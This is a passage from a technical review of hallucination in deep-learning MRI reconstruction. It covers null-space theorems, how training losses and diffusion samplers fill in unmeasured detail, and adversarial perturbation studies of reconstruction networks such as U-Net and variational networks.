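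"Certain" here means that some possible patient would receive a false detail. The patient in the scanner may well be one for whom z is correct, and the theorem gives no probability for either case. The theorem also guarantees the error for just one noise value, though it may occur for more.

A second version of the theorem replaces data consistency with stability, and it explains why training with added noise does not prevent hallucination. Researchers add random noise to the network's inputs so that it learns to return the same image despite the noise. A network that learns this well returns nearly the same image for all measurements within the noise, including those from a different patient. If its outputs are realistic, it must hallucinate details of sizes up to half the diameter of the feasible set.

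Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge that noise may also help by lowering the network's accuracy so far that its images no longer show the detail clearly. A blurred image, like the washed-out text in Colbrook and colleagues' test, contains no invented detail, but it may also hide the lesion that the scan was meant to find.

### How much the assumptions matter

The half-distance limit holds for any output, but the theorem that hallucination is certain holds only under conditions that real networks do not always meet. A basic U-Net, for example, does not check its output against the measurements. Breaking a condition does not make the image correct. An output that contradicts the measurements contains an error that a computer can detect, and an unrealistic output contains one that a radiologist may notice.

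The set of realistic images is harder to specify, because nobody can list them all. If it included every possible array of pixels, the feasible sets would be full of images that don't resemble any patient, and their diameters would be meaningless. A set limited to the scans in a dataset might contain no two images with the same measurements, in which case the kernel size would be zero.

Iagaru and colleagues ran into the second difficulty with fastMRI. They searched more than 16,500 brain slices for two different slices that could have produced the same data at 8× acceleration. Because no suitable noise level is known for this problem, they took the pairs of slices with the closest measurements and checked whether a U-Net could tell the slices in each pair apart. It could, even for the closest pairs, so they found no feasible set with two members.

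This result is weak evidence that such pairs are absent from real anatomy. Slices from two people differ in the shape of the skull, the folds of the cortex and much else, so a dataset is unlikely to contain the same brain with and without a cyst. Iagaru and colleagues proved that diameters estimated from random samples never exceed the true ones and converge to them as the number of samples grows, if sampling can reach every part of the set. For whole brain images, 16,500 samples are evidently far too few, so Iagaru and colleagues constructed the pairs for fastMRI themselves.

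### Experiments on digits and brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues ran a cleaner test on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. They reduced the images to 12 × 12 pixels, which loses at least 640 of the 784 dimensions. They then trained the same type of network three times to restore the originals, once each with noise of size 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in the small images. All three training sets lacked the digits 1, 3 and 4.

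The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. The null space is large, but no two digits in the collection have exactly the same reduced version, so the kernel size without noise is zero. The closest reduced images differ by only 0.2 to 0.4, however, so they can be hard to tell apart once noise is added. At noise level 0.3 some outputs were hallucinations, and at 0.6 the hallucinations were more common and worse. In one case the network turned a 4 into a 9.

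The same digits were missing from all three networks' training data, so the comparison isolates the effect of noise. It shows that the missing digits were not enough to cause hallucinations by themselves, but it does not measure how much they contributed once noise was present.

The digits also show a weakness in the formal definition of hallucination. The 4 that became a 9 met the definition at sizes between 0.70 and 0.90, measured as the average pixel difference in the affected region. But a 7 that the network had restored correctly also met it, at sizes between 0.17 and 0.37, so a person still has to decide which sizes matter.

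For the MRI experiments, the researchers combined the coil images of each fastMRI brain slice into one image and simulated a single-coil scan at 8× acceleration, with evenly spaced lines and 22 fully sampled lines at the centre of k-space. They took a detail from one slice, removed the part that the scan would have recorded, and blended the rest into another slice. The altered slice had almost the same measurements as the unaltered one. If it still looked like a real brain, no method could reliably tell the two apart from their measurements.

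In this way they added blood vessels, removed others, replaced a ventricle (one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities) and inserted a pineal cyst (a cyst on a small gland near the middle of the brain). The altered images looked realistic, and the pasted details closely resembled the originals. The U-Net's reconstructions showed none of these changes. If a patient's brain had looked like the altered slice with the cyst, the network would have left the cyst out of the reconstruction.

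A larger mass gave a different result because much of it was visible in the measurements. The part that remained after the projection looked very different from the original mass, so no data-consistent method could produce that mass from the unaltered slice's data. Size is a likely reason, since broad shapes lie mostly at the centre of k-space, which the scan measures fully. The pasted cyst had been adjusted to be invisible. The experiment shows that a realistic cyst can be invisible to an 8× single-coil scan, but not how many real cysts are. Additional coils would make some of them visible.

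In one of these cases, the researchers also checked whether noise would expose the error. They kept the 11 noisy reconstructions that were closer to the false image than to the true one. These differed from the first false reconstruction by at most about 1% of the size of the error. Repeated scans could therefore show the same false anatomy and appear to confirm it.

A larger test used 2,000 pairs, each made by replacing the ventricle in a slice with one from another slice. The researchers discarded a pair if its measurements differed too much, a reconstruction contradicted its data, or the two reconstructions were too different, which left 1,686 pairs. For each, they compared the larger of the U-Net's errors on the two images with the distance between those images. The error was rarely as low as half the distance, but it was usually of the same order of magnitude. Sometimes it exceeded the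 distance, because the network often returned a ventricle that matched neither image.

The test measures how far a standard network is from the best possible worst-case error when two images are nearly indistinguishable. An ideal method would have returned the average of the two ventricles, but the U-Net did not. The selection discarded pairs that the network could tell apart and kept those to which the theorem applies, so the figure of 1,686, or 84%, is not a hallucination rate.

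### What a data-consistency check cannot detect

Any reconstruction can be split into a part that the scan measures and a part that it does not:

x̂ = A⁺Ax̂ + (I − A⁺A)x̂

Here the operator I leaves an image unchanged, and A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, turns measurements into the smallest image that fits them as closely as possible. For a single-coil scan, A⁺ amounts to zero-filling. Because AA⁺A = A, applying A to the second part gives Ax̂ − AA⁺Ax̂ = 0, so the second part has no effect on the simulated measurements. A data-consistency check compares Ax̂ with y, so it tests only the first part.

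In the four-pixel scan, suppose the method returns (1, 0, 1, 0) and the patient is (0, 1, 0, 1):

| | Whole image | Measured part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| Patient | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (−½, ½, −½, ½) |

The measured parts agree exactly, and the null-space parts are opposites. Bhadra and colleagues point out that anyone with the data can therefore compute the error in the measured part, apart from noise, but needs the true image to compute the error in the null-space part.

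Noise also hides errors that change the measurements slightly. An error of size s in a direction that A shrinks by a factor σ changes the measurements by only σs. A sensible check has to accept any mismatch that noise could have caused, so it misses the error if noise could account for a change of σs. In the two-coil scan, noise of 0.03 is enough for the wrong striped pattern to pass this check.

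The check is still worth running, because networks also lose details that the scan did record, and better training can correct such losses. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, describe small features that disappear from the reconstruction even though the sampled data contain them. They suggest that training on too few examples of some abnormalities may be a cause. When they retrained a network to give such features more weight, it missed fewer of them, without any change to the scan.

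When a lesion is missing from a reconstruction, the network may have discarded it, or the scan may not have captured it. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* that it is not clear in advance which explanation applies. If a full scan is available, researchers can compute how much the lesion changes the undersampled measurements and compare this change with the noise. A change well above 2ε means the network discarded usable information. If the change is below 2ε, the scan may not have distinguished the lesion from healthy tissue, and the remedy is to measure more lines or different ones, or to reduce the noise.

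### Errors on familiar scans

These derivations hold even when the patient comes from the same population as the training data. Suppose half of all patients have the image (1, 0, 1, 0) and half have (0, 1, 0, 1), and a network trains on millions of scans from this population. For any single output, the errors on the two images add up to at least 2, so the average error across patients is at least 1.

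*Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) generalises this calculation. The average kernel size is roughly the average distance between images that produce the same measurement, and no method's average error can be less than half of it. Researchers can compute this limit from sample images before training a model, if they can find or generate images that produce the same measurements. The paper does this for microscopy and satellite images, but not for MRI.

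A method can have a low average error and still fail on the patients who matter most. If only one patient in a hundred is (0, 1, 0, 1), a method that always returns (1, 0, 1, 0) has an average error of 0.02, almost exactly the lowest possible. Yet it is completely wrong about all the rare patients, even though they belong to the population it trained on.

Bhadra and colleagues compared null-space errors on familiar and unfamiliar brain images. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult images from fastMRI, using simulated single-coil scans at 3× acceleration. They then tested it on 69 other adult images and on 69 images of children from an epilepsy surgery dataset, taken with different scanners. In an example from the adult group, the U-Net made smaller null-space errors than two methods that don't learn from earlier scans, but it still made some mild errors in fine structures. On the children's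 images, its errors were comparable to those of the other two methods, and false structures appeared. The shift made the null-space errors worse, but the U-Net also made them on adult brains like those in its training data.

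## How the training objective decides what fills the gap

Missing measurements guarantee that a method will be wrong about some patients. The training objective, also called the loss function, is the quantity that training minimizes. It largely determines which patients the method gets wrong and whether the errors look like blur or like anatomy.

### A lesion that leaves no trace in the data

Suppose that a lesion of brightness 1 lies wholly in the null space, that healthy tissue there has brightness 0, and that 5% of the patients in the training data have the lesion. The measurements contain no clue to who they are. If a network draws the spot at brightness c in everyone, its expected squared error is

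0.05(1 − c)² + 0.95c²

The minimum is at c = 0.05, where the error is 0.0475. Training on squared error therefore pushes the network towards drawing the lesion at a twentieth of its true brightness in every patient, whether or not they have it, and a radiologist would probably overlook something so faint. In general, expected squared error is lowest for the average of all the images that could have produced the data, weighted by their probability. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that an average of valid images is not necessarily valid itself, which is why such reconstructions look blurred.

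A second rule returns the single most probable image. Here that image has no lesion, so the rule always erases the lesion and has an expected error of 0.05. Training on absolute error has the same effect, because the expected absolute error, 0.05(1 − c) + 0.95c, is smallest at c = 0.

A sampler picks one image at random from those that fit the data, in proportion to their probability, as diffusion models aim to do. An ideal sampler draws the lesion in 5% of scans, whether or not the patient has it. It erases a real lesion in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of all patients and adds a false one in another 4.75%, so its expected error is 0.095.

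| Rule | Brightness drawn | Expected squared error, 5% of patients have the lesion | Expected squared error, 50% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | always 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |
| Most probable image | always 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Sampler | 1 in 5% of scans, otherwise 0 | 0.095 | 0.5 |

The last column is for a clinic where half the patients have the lesion but the methods still rely on the original training data. Retraining on the clinic's patients would help only the squared-error network, which would then draw the lesion at 0.5 and have an error of 0.25. The other two methods' errors would stay at 0.5. So about 0.20 of the squared-error network's 0.4525 error comes from the mismatch with its training data, and the remaining 0.25 from the missing measurement.

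Real networks only approximate these rules. A training set seldom contains two images with almost the same measurements, so a network rarely has both images to average.

The most probable image can also be atypical. Blau and Michaeli filled a picture with 100 small images and added noise. They drew the images at random from a collection in which one in eleven was blank and the rest were handwritten digits. Minimising squared error produced blurred digits, while choosing the most probable image produced more and more blanks as the noise increased. All blanks are identical, whereas every handwritten digit is slightly different, so the blank is the most probable single image even though most images contain a digit. Lesions also differ from patient to patient, so a search for the most probable image could favour healthy tissue.

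### Accuracy against realism

No real patient has a lesion of brightness 0.05, so a loss that rewards realism rules this output out. Adversarial training does this through its discriminator. Blau and Michaeli measure realism by the success rate of the best possible discriminator, shown one image at a time:

½ + ½ d_TV

Here d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of images give to any event. In the lesion example, the squared-error rule is the most accurate, but its outputs always contain a faint spot that real images don't have, so the discriminator's success rate is 100%. The most-probable rule produces a lesion in 0% of images instead of 5%, so the success rate is 52.5%. The sampler is the least accurate, but the discriminator can only guess against it, so the success rate is 50%.

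Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. For each permitted average error D, they define P(D) as the smallest achievable distance between the distribution of a method's outputs and that of real images. P(D) can only fall or stay level as D rises. This holds for any measure of error, so replacing squared error with a better measure does not remove the trade-off. For squared error, perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum error. The lesion sampler's error is exactly twice the minimum, 0.095 instead of 0.0475.

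Perfect realism in this sense is a property of all the outputs taken together, so a method that ignored the scan and returned a random real image would also have it.

In practice, developers usually add the adversarial term to an ordinary error term, and Blau and Michaeli show that this is a principled way to approach the curve. In the lesion example, even a small weight on the adversarial term favours erasing the lesion. If a network always returns the same image for the same data and minimises the squared error plus λ times the total variation distance, its loss is 0.0475 + λ for the faint spot and 0.05 + 0.05λ for complete erasure. Erasure therefore has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.0026. A real discriminator would be less sensitive, since noise can hide a faint spot, but it would still push the network away from the average image and towards a typical-looking one.

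Perceptual losses compare images through the inner layers of another network, often one trained to recognise photographs. The loss is ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x̂)‖², where ψ(x) is the list of values those layers compute from x. The best output is the image whose values lie closest to the average of the lists for the images with and without the lesion, weighted by how likely each image is. Because only 5% of patients have the lesion, that output will usually not show it.

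Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, extended the trade-off to hallucination. They measure the spread of a method's errors by entropy power, which for a single Gaussian variable is simply the variance. The inherent uncertainty N is the entropy power of the true image once the measurements are known. They proved that perfect realism requires an error spread of at least 2N. For one Gaussian variable measured with noise, and a method that adds random noise to the best estimate, the smallest possible spread is

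U(P) = N [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²]

where P is the distance between the outputs and the images that could explain the data. At P = 0 the bracket equals 2. At P = 0.25 it has already fallen to 1.25, so in this example giving up a little realism removes most of the extra uncertainty. Their experiments, on filling in and sharpening photographs, followed the same pattern. Entropy power doesn't distinguish a false structure from random noise of the same spread, however, so the theorem limits how reliable a realistic image can be but does not count hallucinations.

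### Tumours added and removed by image translation

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed early on, in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, that rewarding a network for realistic images can change a diagnosis. They trained networks to convert FLAIR MR images into T1-weighted ones. They had 1,700 synthetic brain slices, half with tumours, and set aside 300 for testing. They trained 33 models, one for each combination of three losses and 11 proportions of tumour images in the target data, from 0% to 100%.

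The first loss came from CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images. A discriminator compares its outputs with real T1 images, and a second network is trained to convert each output back into the original FLAIR image. The second was a conditional adversarial loss, whose discriminator receives each input together with its output. The third was absolute error alone. A separate classifier, which was 80% accurate on the test set, then labelled each converted image as showing a tumour or not.

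CycleGAN changed the apparent diagnosis most. As the proportion of tumours in CycleGAN's target data increased, the classifier labelled more of the test images as tumours, although the test patients stayed the same. A model whose target data contained only healthy T1 images removed tumours, and one whose target data contained only tumour images added them to healthy brains. The conversion back to FLAIR did not prevent this, since a network can hide the information it needs for that conversion elsewhere in the image.

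The conditional loss gave more stable labels, but its pixel errors still varied with the training mix. The model trained with absolute error was the least affected, and failed mainly when it had to convert tumours after training on no tumour images. When all its training images contained tumours, it still converted healthy brains well, probably because every tumour image also contains healthy tissue.

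The input here was a complete image in which the tumour was usually visible, so these errors came from the loss and the training data, not from missing k-space. The comparison was not entirely even, because only CycleGAN had to learn from unpaired images with different tumour rates in its source and target data. Reconstruction networks normally train on matched pairs, which should make such dramatic changes less likely.

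Adversarial networks raise a similar concern in the related task of artifact correction. *Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction* (Yu, Mdletshe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 studies of networks that remove motion blur and other flaws from brain scans. It lists hallucination as an obstacle in 12 of the studies, and says a likely cause is that some methods, particularly adversarial ones, tend to alter sound anatomy.

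### What data-consistency layers repair

A data-consistency layer corrects the measured k-space values in a network's output. It can restore a recorded detail that the network smoothed away, and remove an invented detail that contradicts the data. It leaves the null-space lesion as the network reconstructed it, whether at 0.05, 0 or 1. Heckel and colleagues describe an adversarial design with such a layer between the generator and the discriminator. The discriminator then receives only images that fit the data, but it still scores them higher when they fill in what the scan did not measure with something typical-looking.

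Many lesions fall between these extremes because the scan records them weakly. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) describes what a prior does to them. For one component of the image, let r be its variance among healthy people divided by the variance of the noise in its measurement. In the simplest Gaussian model, the reconstruction keeps a fraction r/(1 + r) of any departure from the healthy average. A lesion keeps 90% of its contrast in that component at r = 9, half at r = 1, and none at r = 0, where there is no measurement.

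One study tested eight diffusion and flow samplers (flow models are close relatives of diffusion models) on brain images with real tumours. The samplers were trained only on tumour-free slices, and the simulated scans measured 64 of 256 k-space lines. At normal noise, the samplers kept 89–93% of the tumours' contrast. At eight times that noise, the four retested kept only 72–84%. The proposed remedy, selective anchoring, fixes the well-measured components at their measured values and generates only the rest. A wrapper of this kind can therefore protect only what the scan measured. At the higher noise level, it restored between 1.8 and 10 percentage points of the contrast. With anchoring, an automatic test still detected only 10.1% of the smallest tumours (11–23 mm across), up from 6.9%, at one false alarm per four slices.

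### How diffusion models add detail

Each round of a diffusion reconstruction has a prior step, which removes some of the noise, and a measurement step, which corrects the image towards the data. In the four-pixel scan, the measurement step cannot push the image towards one striped pattern over the other. The starting noise and the random numbers added during reconstruction determine which pattern begins to form, and later prior steps sharpen it.

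*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the prior step introduces unsupported detail. It modified only the prior step of a common method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), so that the step relied less on directions that change under a small displacement of the image. In one deblurring test, DPS added part of a pair of glasses to a face, but the modified version did not. When people compared reconstructions of faces with a missing square, the majority preferred the modified version in 91.9% of the cases that were not ties. These results are good evidence that the prior step contributes, though they come from photographs rather than MRI. *MPFlow* (2026) notes that in MRI, data consistency reduces some hallucinations, but others can persist unless the method changes the prior step or gains more information.

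DPS also simplifies the measurement step. A half-denoised image could still become many different clean images, and DPS compares only their average with the data. The average of an image that is too bright and one that is too dark can match the measurements even if neither image does. According to *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026), methods of this type are known to perform poorly when the data fit several distinct images, which is when a sampler would be most useful.

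Diffusion models can still do better than adversarial ones. In *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS*, a 2025 paper on enhancing MR scans, an adversarial network called ESRGAN added false structure to a high-field scan, while the paper's diffusion method, which enforces data consistency, added no visible false structure. Diffusion images can also satisfy radiologists at modest acceleration. *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) compared standard images with diffusion reconstructions from half the data (2× acceleration). A blinded neuroradiologist rated the overall quality of images from 80 patients, and the average was 4.8 for diffusion and 4.5 for the standard method. With several coils, few different images fit the data from a 2× scan, so this result is weak evidence about performance at 8× or 12×.

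### When repeated samples agree

Because a sampler can run many times on the same data, its outputs could in principle show a radiologist where the scan is ambiguous. In the lesion example, even an ideal sampler draws the lesion only 5% of the time, so the chance that n samples all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. For a patient who has the lesion, three samples all show healthy tissue 86% of the time, and 16 samples do so 44% of the time. It takes 59 samples to reach a 95% chance that at least one shows the lesion. These chances are the same for a patient with identical scan data but no lesion, so the samples can show that the scan is ambiguous but can't determine whether the lesion is there.

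*A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) tested three common sampling algorithms on four problems, using artificial signals with a known distribution so that the correct range of answers could be computed. None of the algorithms produced calibrated samples, so a lesion that has a 5% probability may appear in more or less than 5% of the samples.

Samplers can vary the k-space values that the scanner recorded too much or too little. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Measured-Subspace Consistency*, found that some samplers, including DPS, vary these values, so part of their apparent uncertainty is unrelated to missing data. Putting the recorded values back at the end reduced this variation by a median factor of 16.5 for DPS across five types of brain image and largely preserved the variation in the unmeasured values. But recorded values contain noise, and a sampler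 that copies them exactly into every image makes them look certain. In the tests by Tricard and colleagues, intervals that should have contained the true value of a well-measured component 90% of the time did so only 68.3% of the time, averaged over the eight samplers. For one that copies the measured values, the figure was 32.0%. These components should vary as much as the noise would cause them to, which Lee and Choi also accept for noisy scans.

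Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, examined whether repeated reconstructions miss the same injuries. They used knee scans from fastMRI+, which adds labels for injuries and disease to fastMRI, and reconstructed each image three times with each of three methods. For two methods, they ran a diffusion model three times, and for the third, they trained three variational networks from different random starting points. They used an automatic detector instead of a radiologist to look for the injuries. Each method missed some of the same labelled injuries in all three reconstructions, often because the images were too smooth. The lost details included a thinning of the cartilage and a severe ligament sprain.

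They then deliberately searched for alternative reconstructions. Their method starts from a finished reconstruction and changes regions that might contain an injury so that a second detection network's response to them changes as much as possible. It limits the total change and restores the measured k-space values after each step. With three images made this way, the detector found more of the labelled injuries than with three ordinary reconstructions, and its precision did not fall. In one version, a simulated user marked the suspicious region with a box based on the true label, but the fully automatic version also found more injuries than the ordinary reconstructions did.

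The alternatives fit the recorded data as well as the original does, so agreement among ordinary samples had not ruled out these injuries. However, an alternative image with a torn ligament is not evidence that the patient has one, because the method deliberately searches for such images. Morshuis and colleagues suggest that a clinician could acquire more measurements when the alternatives disagree.

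## How small changes to the input alter the reconstruction

A slight change in the measurements should change the reconstructed image only slightly, and under ordinary noise it usually does. But researchers can also search for the small change that most degrades a given network's reconstruction, and such searches have turned good reconstructions into badly wrong ones. How much this matters for patients depends on whether older methods are any less vulnerable to the same kind of search, and whether a real scanner could produce such a change.

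### Searching for the worst perturbation

Let f be a reconstruction method, x an image and y = Ax its measurements. Adding a small change r to the image turns the measurements into y + Ar. The search looks for an r that makes ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large while ‖r‖ stays small. One way to do this is to

maximise ½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where λ sets the penalty on the size of r. A network is a chain of differentiable operations, so a computer can calculate how this quantity responds to every pixel of r. It nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the quantity, recalculates, and repeats. Stopping early gives a smaller perturbation. Another version fixes a maximum size for r and scales it back after any step that exceeds the limit.

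A perturbation found this way can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. Suppose the data consist of 10,000 numbers, and a method magnifies errors in one direction by 100 and leaves errors in all other directions unchanged. An error of size ε entirely in that direction changes the image by 100ε. Random noise of size ε spreads over all 10,000 directions, so only about ε/100 of it falls in the magnified one, and the image changes by about 1.4ε in total. A test with random noise would therefore show almost nothing wrong. Any method that separates images with nearly identical measurements must have such directions, as the two-coil scan showed.

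The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether it is added to the image or to the measured data. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, argue that a search over image changes misses some of the worst cases. If a scanner measures the second of two pixels at a tenth of its strength, a reconstruction method may multiply that measurement by ten to compensate. Changing the second pixel by 0.1 then changes the output by 0.1, but an error of 0.1 in its measurement changes the output by 1. The distinction disappears in a single-coil scan with a normalised Fourier transform, because every possible data error corresponds to an image change of the same size. With 15 coils that each record 15% of k-space, there are 2.25 measured values per pixel, so almost no data error corresponds exactly to an image change.

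### Three tests on six networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) used this search as the first of three tests for reconstruction networks. The second test added small but clearly visible details to the image, and the third gave the network more data per image than it had in training. Two of the six networks they tested were for computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-ray projections.

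| Network | Scan and share of data measured | Training images | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Single-coil MRI, 60% | Brains, with noise added to the data | Tiny perturbations deformed the image; an inserted heart survived without them |
| DAGAN | Single-coil MRI, 20% | Brains | Blurred inserted symbols; worse with more data |
| Deep MRI | Single-coil MRI, 33% | Hearts | Tiny perturbations caused severe artifacts; recovered inserted symbols; better with more data |
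| MRI-VN | 15-coil MRI, 15% | Knees | Tiny perturbations caused misleading artifacts; lost some detail in symbols; no better with more data |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Medical CT images | Moderately unstable to tiny perturbations; worse with more data |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | Ellipses only | Erased inserted symbols; steepest decline with more data |

For Deep MRI, stopping the search at three points gave three perturbations of increasing size, all almost invisible in the image. The largest distorted the reconstruction so badly that a clinician would have rejected it, while the smallest produced an artifact that was hard to dismiss as unphysical. A smaller perturbation can therefore be more dangerous in practice, and a test that records only the size of the damage would wrongly rank the largest as worse.

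AUTOMAP failed differently when Antun and colleagues drew a faint heart symbol into a brain image and added four perturbations of growing size to the measurements. As the perturbations grew, the heart faded from the reconstruction and finally vanished, while the rest of the image filled with something like white noise. Noise is a standard flaw in MRI, so a radiologist might not suspect the network. The variational network, MRI-VN, also produced substantial artifacts from a perturbation that was barely visible even when enlarged. The same perturbed data hardly affected the images produced by sparse reconstruction methods.

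The inserted details were playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT". None of them appeared in Ell 50's reconstruction, perhaps unsurprisingly, since that network was trained only on ellipses. But Deep MRI's training data had no letters or card symbols either, and it recovered them well, even when the researchers reduced the sampled share of k-space from 33% to 25%. A detail's absence from the training data was therefore not enough to make a network erase it. MRI-VN did lose inserted details, but it was also weak at reconstructing fine detail in general.

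Deep MRI was also among the networks whose reconstructions were badly damaged by tiny perturbations. More generally, Antun and colleagues found that networks that were very stable in one of these two tests tended to be very unstable in the other. A developer who checks only that a network keeps small lesions could therefore approve one whose reconstructions can be badly damaged by a slight data error.

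The extra-data test separates the effects of training from those of missing measurements. Adding k-space lines can only shrink the null space, so the measurements rule out more wrong images. If the reconstruction still gets worse, the network must be relying on the sampling pattern it trained with. DAGAN and both CT networks got worse, MRI-VN stayed level, and only Deep MRI improved as compressed sensing does. AUTOMAP cannot accept a different amount of data. Philips scanners with compressed sensing let the user change the undersampling for every scan, and Antun and colleagues warn that a hospital might need hundreds of separately trained networks to offer the same choice.

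### Whether compressed sensing is more stable

Antun and colleagues designed each perturbation to damage a particular network and then applied it to the sparse method. The test showed, as they intended, that the data still contained enough information for a good image. It did not show that the sparse method is stable, because a perturbation designed to damage that method might look completely different.

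Darestani and colleagues therefore searched against each method separately, in the experiment on ten knee images described earlier. The scans were multi-coil at 4× acceleration, and the perturbations measured up to 8% of the k-space data. For the U-Net and the variational network, they calculated gradients directly. That is harder for ℓ₁ minimisation, whose output is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. They adjusted a candidate image z and a perturbation e together, so as to

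minimise ½‖Az − (y + e)‖² + λR(z) − β‖z − x‖²

where R(z) is the ℓ₁ norm of the image's wavelet coefficients. The first two terms ask for an image that compressed sensing would accept, and the last rewards distance from the true image x. They then threw the candidate image away, kept e, and ran an ordinary ℓ₁ reconstruction on the perturbed data to see the damage.

The damage was significant, and it was similar when they replaced wavelets with two other common transforms. They also applied every perturbation to every method. A perturbation designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ₁ minimisation, which agrees with Antun and colleagues' result, and one designed for ℓ₁ minimisation had only a mild effect on the U-Net. The ConvDecoder, an untrained network that they fit from scratch to each patient's data, was also vulnerable, so learning from earlier scans cannot be the only source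 of instability.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, found a learned method, a U-Net, more robust than a classical one. The classical method was total variation minimisation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat regions with sharp edges. They wrote its iterations as the layers of a network so that they could use gradients to search for small input changes that damage its reconstructions, as is usually done with learned methods. However, the result of such a comparison can depend on what is measured. If it is the total error after the perturbation, one method can have a lower error because its reconstruction was more accurate before the perturbation, even if the perturbation changes its output more.

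None of these searches can establish which method is more stable. The objective has many local maxima, and a search that stops at one may miss a much worse perturbation. Suppose one search raises a network's error to 20% and another raises the error of compressed sensing to 15%. The true worst cases could still be 20% for the network and 40% for compressed sensing. A search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so it can prove that a method is unstable but not that it is stable. Darestani and colleagues make this point about their own results, in which the ConvDecoder looked slightly more robust than the U-Net and ℓ₁ minimisation, and the variational network slightly less.

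A proof of stability needs an upper bound on the error that covers every perturbation. Compressed sensing has one when its conditions hold, but the bound can be very loose. For example, the noise constant from Candes, Romberg and Tao is about 12, so if the measurements are scaled to about the size of the image, the bound allows a perturbation of 8% to cause an error of up to 96%. Some sparse methods have done well in tests, including the FIRENET, which held up when Colbrook and colleagues searched for harmful perturbations. Some sparse methods are therefore stable in some scans, and proofs support this. However, Heckel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was no conclusive evidence for the broader claim that networks as a class are more fragile.

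### Perturbations that draw a chosen detail

The searches described so far looked for large errors of any kind. In 2026, Buğday tested whether a perturbation can make a network produce a particular false detail without changing the rest of the image. The experiment used pretrained versions of a U-Net and an end-to-end variational network on fastMRI scans of knees and brains.

The chosen detail was a short white line in the middle of the image. The target was the network's normal reconstruction with this line drawn onto it, and the aim of the search was to find a change to the k-space data that would make the network produce that target. The search objective combined the average squared difference from the target in the small region around the line with the average squared difference from the normal reconstruction everywhere else. The search took 150 steps, altered only the real part of each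 complex k-space value, and could change no value by more than 10⁻⁶.

The table gives the average effect. Differences are root-mean-square values, expressed as a percentage of the image's overall magnitude. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

| Network | Scans | Difference between zero-filled inputs | Difference between reconstructions | SSIM of reconstructions |
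|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, single-coil | 1% | 17% | 0.95 |
| U-Net | Knee, multi-coil | 2% | 23% | 0.82 |
| U-Net | Brain, multi-coil | 1% | 76% | 0.68 |
| Variational network | Knee, multi-coil | 2% | 42% | 0.93 |
| Variational network | Brain, multi-coil | 1% | 10% | 0.98 |

Both networks magnified the change by a factor of roughly ten or more. The results varied widely between scans, and for the U-Net on brains the standard deviation was larger than the average. Which network was more fragile depended on the metric. On multi-coil knees, the variational network did worse by root-mean-square difference and the U-Net did worse by SSIM. The variational network's data-consistency steps gave it no clear protection, which is understandable, since they pull the image towards data that the search has already altered.

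These differences are far too large to come from a thin line alone. In many examples, the distortion spread well beyond the target region. In brains it tended to resemble extra cortical grooves, and in knees it changed the shape of the joint. The search produced realistic false anatomy, though often not the intended detail. The researchers judged the realism themselves and did not have radiologists read the images.

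Buğday also treats the very low final value of the objective, around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. That value is hard to interpret because it depends on the units of the image. In the single-coil scans, changes of at most 10⁻⁶ were about 1% of the input, so a typical pixel value must have been around 10⁻⁴ or lower, and the square of 10⁻⁴ is already 10⁻⁸. The visible distortions and large output differences are better evidence of success.

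The last part of the experiment tested whether the errors could be detected without a full scan. It compared each network's image with a total variation reconstruction of the same data, on the assumption that the classical method would not hallucinate. If the perturbation had affected only the network, the two images should have differed more than usual, but the measured differences for perturbed and unperturbed scans overlapped almost completely. Even with clean data, the two methods evidently produce images different enough to mask the false detail.

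### Random noise and patient movement

Nobody tampers with the data inside a hospital scanner, but Buğday concludes that such hallucinations could easily arise from noise alone. That claim needs a comparison with random noise of the same size, which the experiment doesn't include.

Antun and colleagues offer some evidence that a perturbation need not be exact to cause harm. They took the smallest perturbation for Deep MRI and added a random one a quarter of its size, and the same artifact appeared. They infer that a region of harmful perturbations surrounds the one they found. This is consistent with the theorem in *The Troublesome Kernel* that random noise has some chance of causing such failures.

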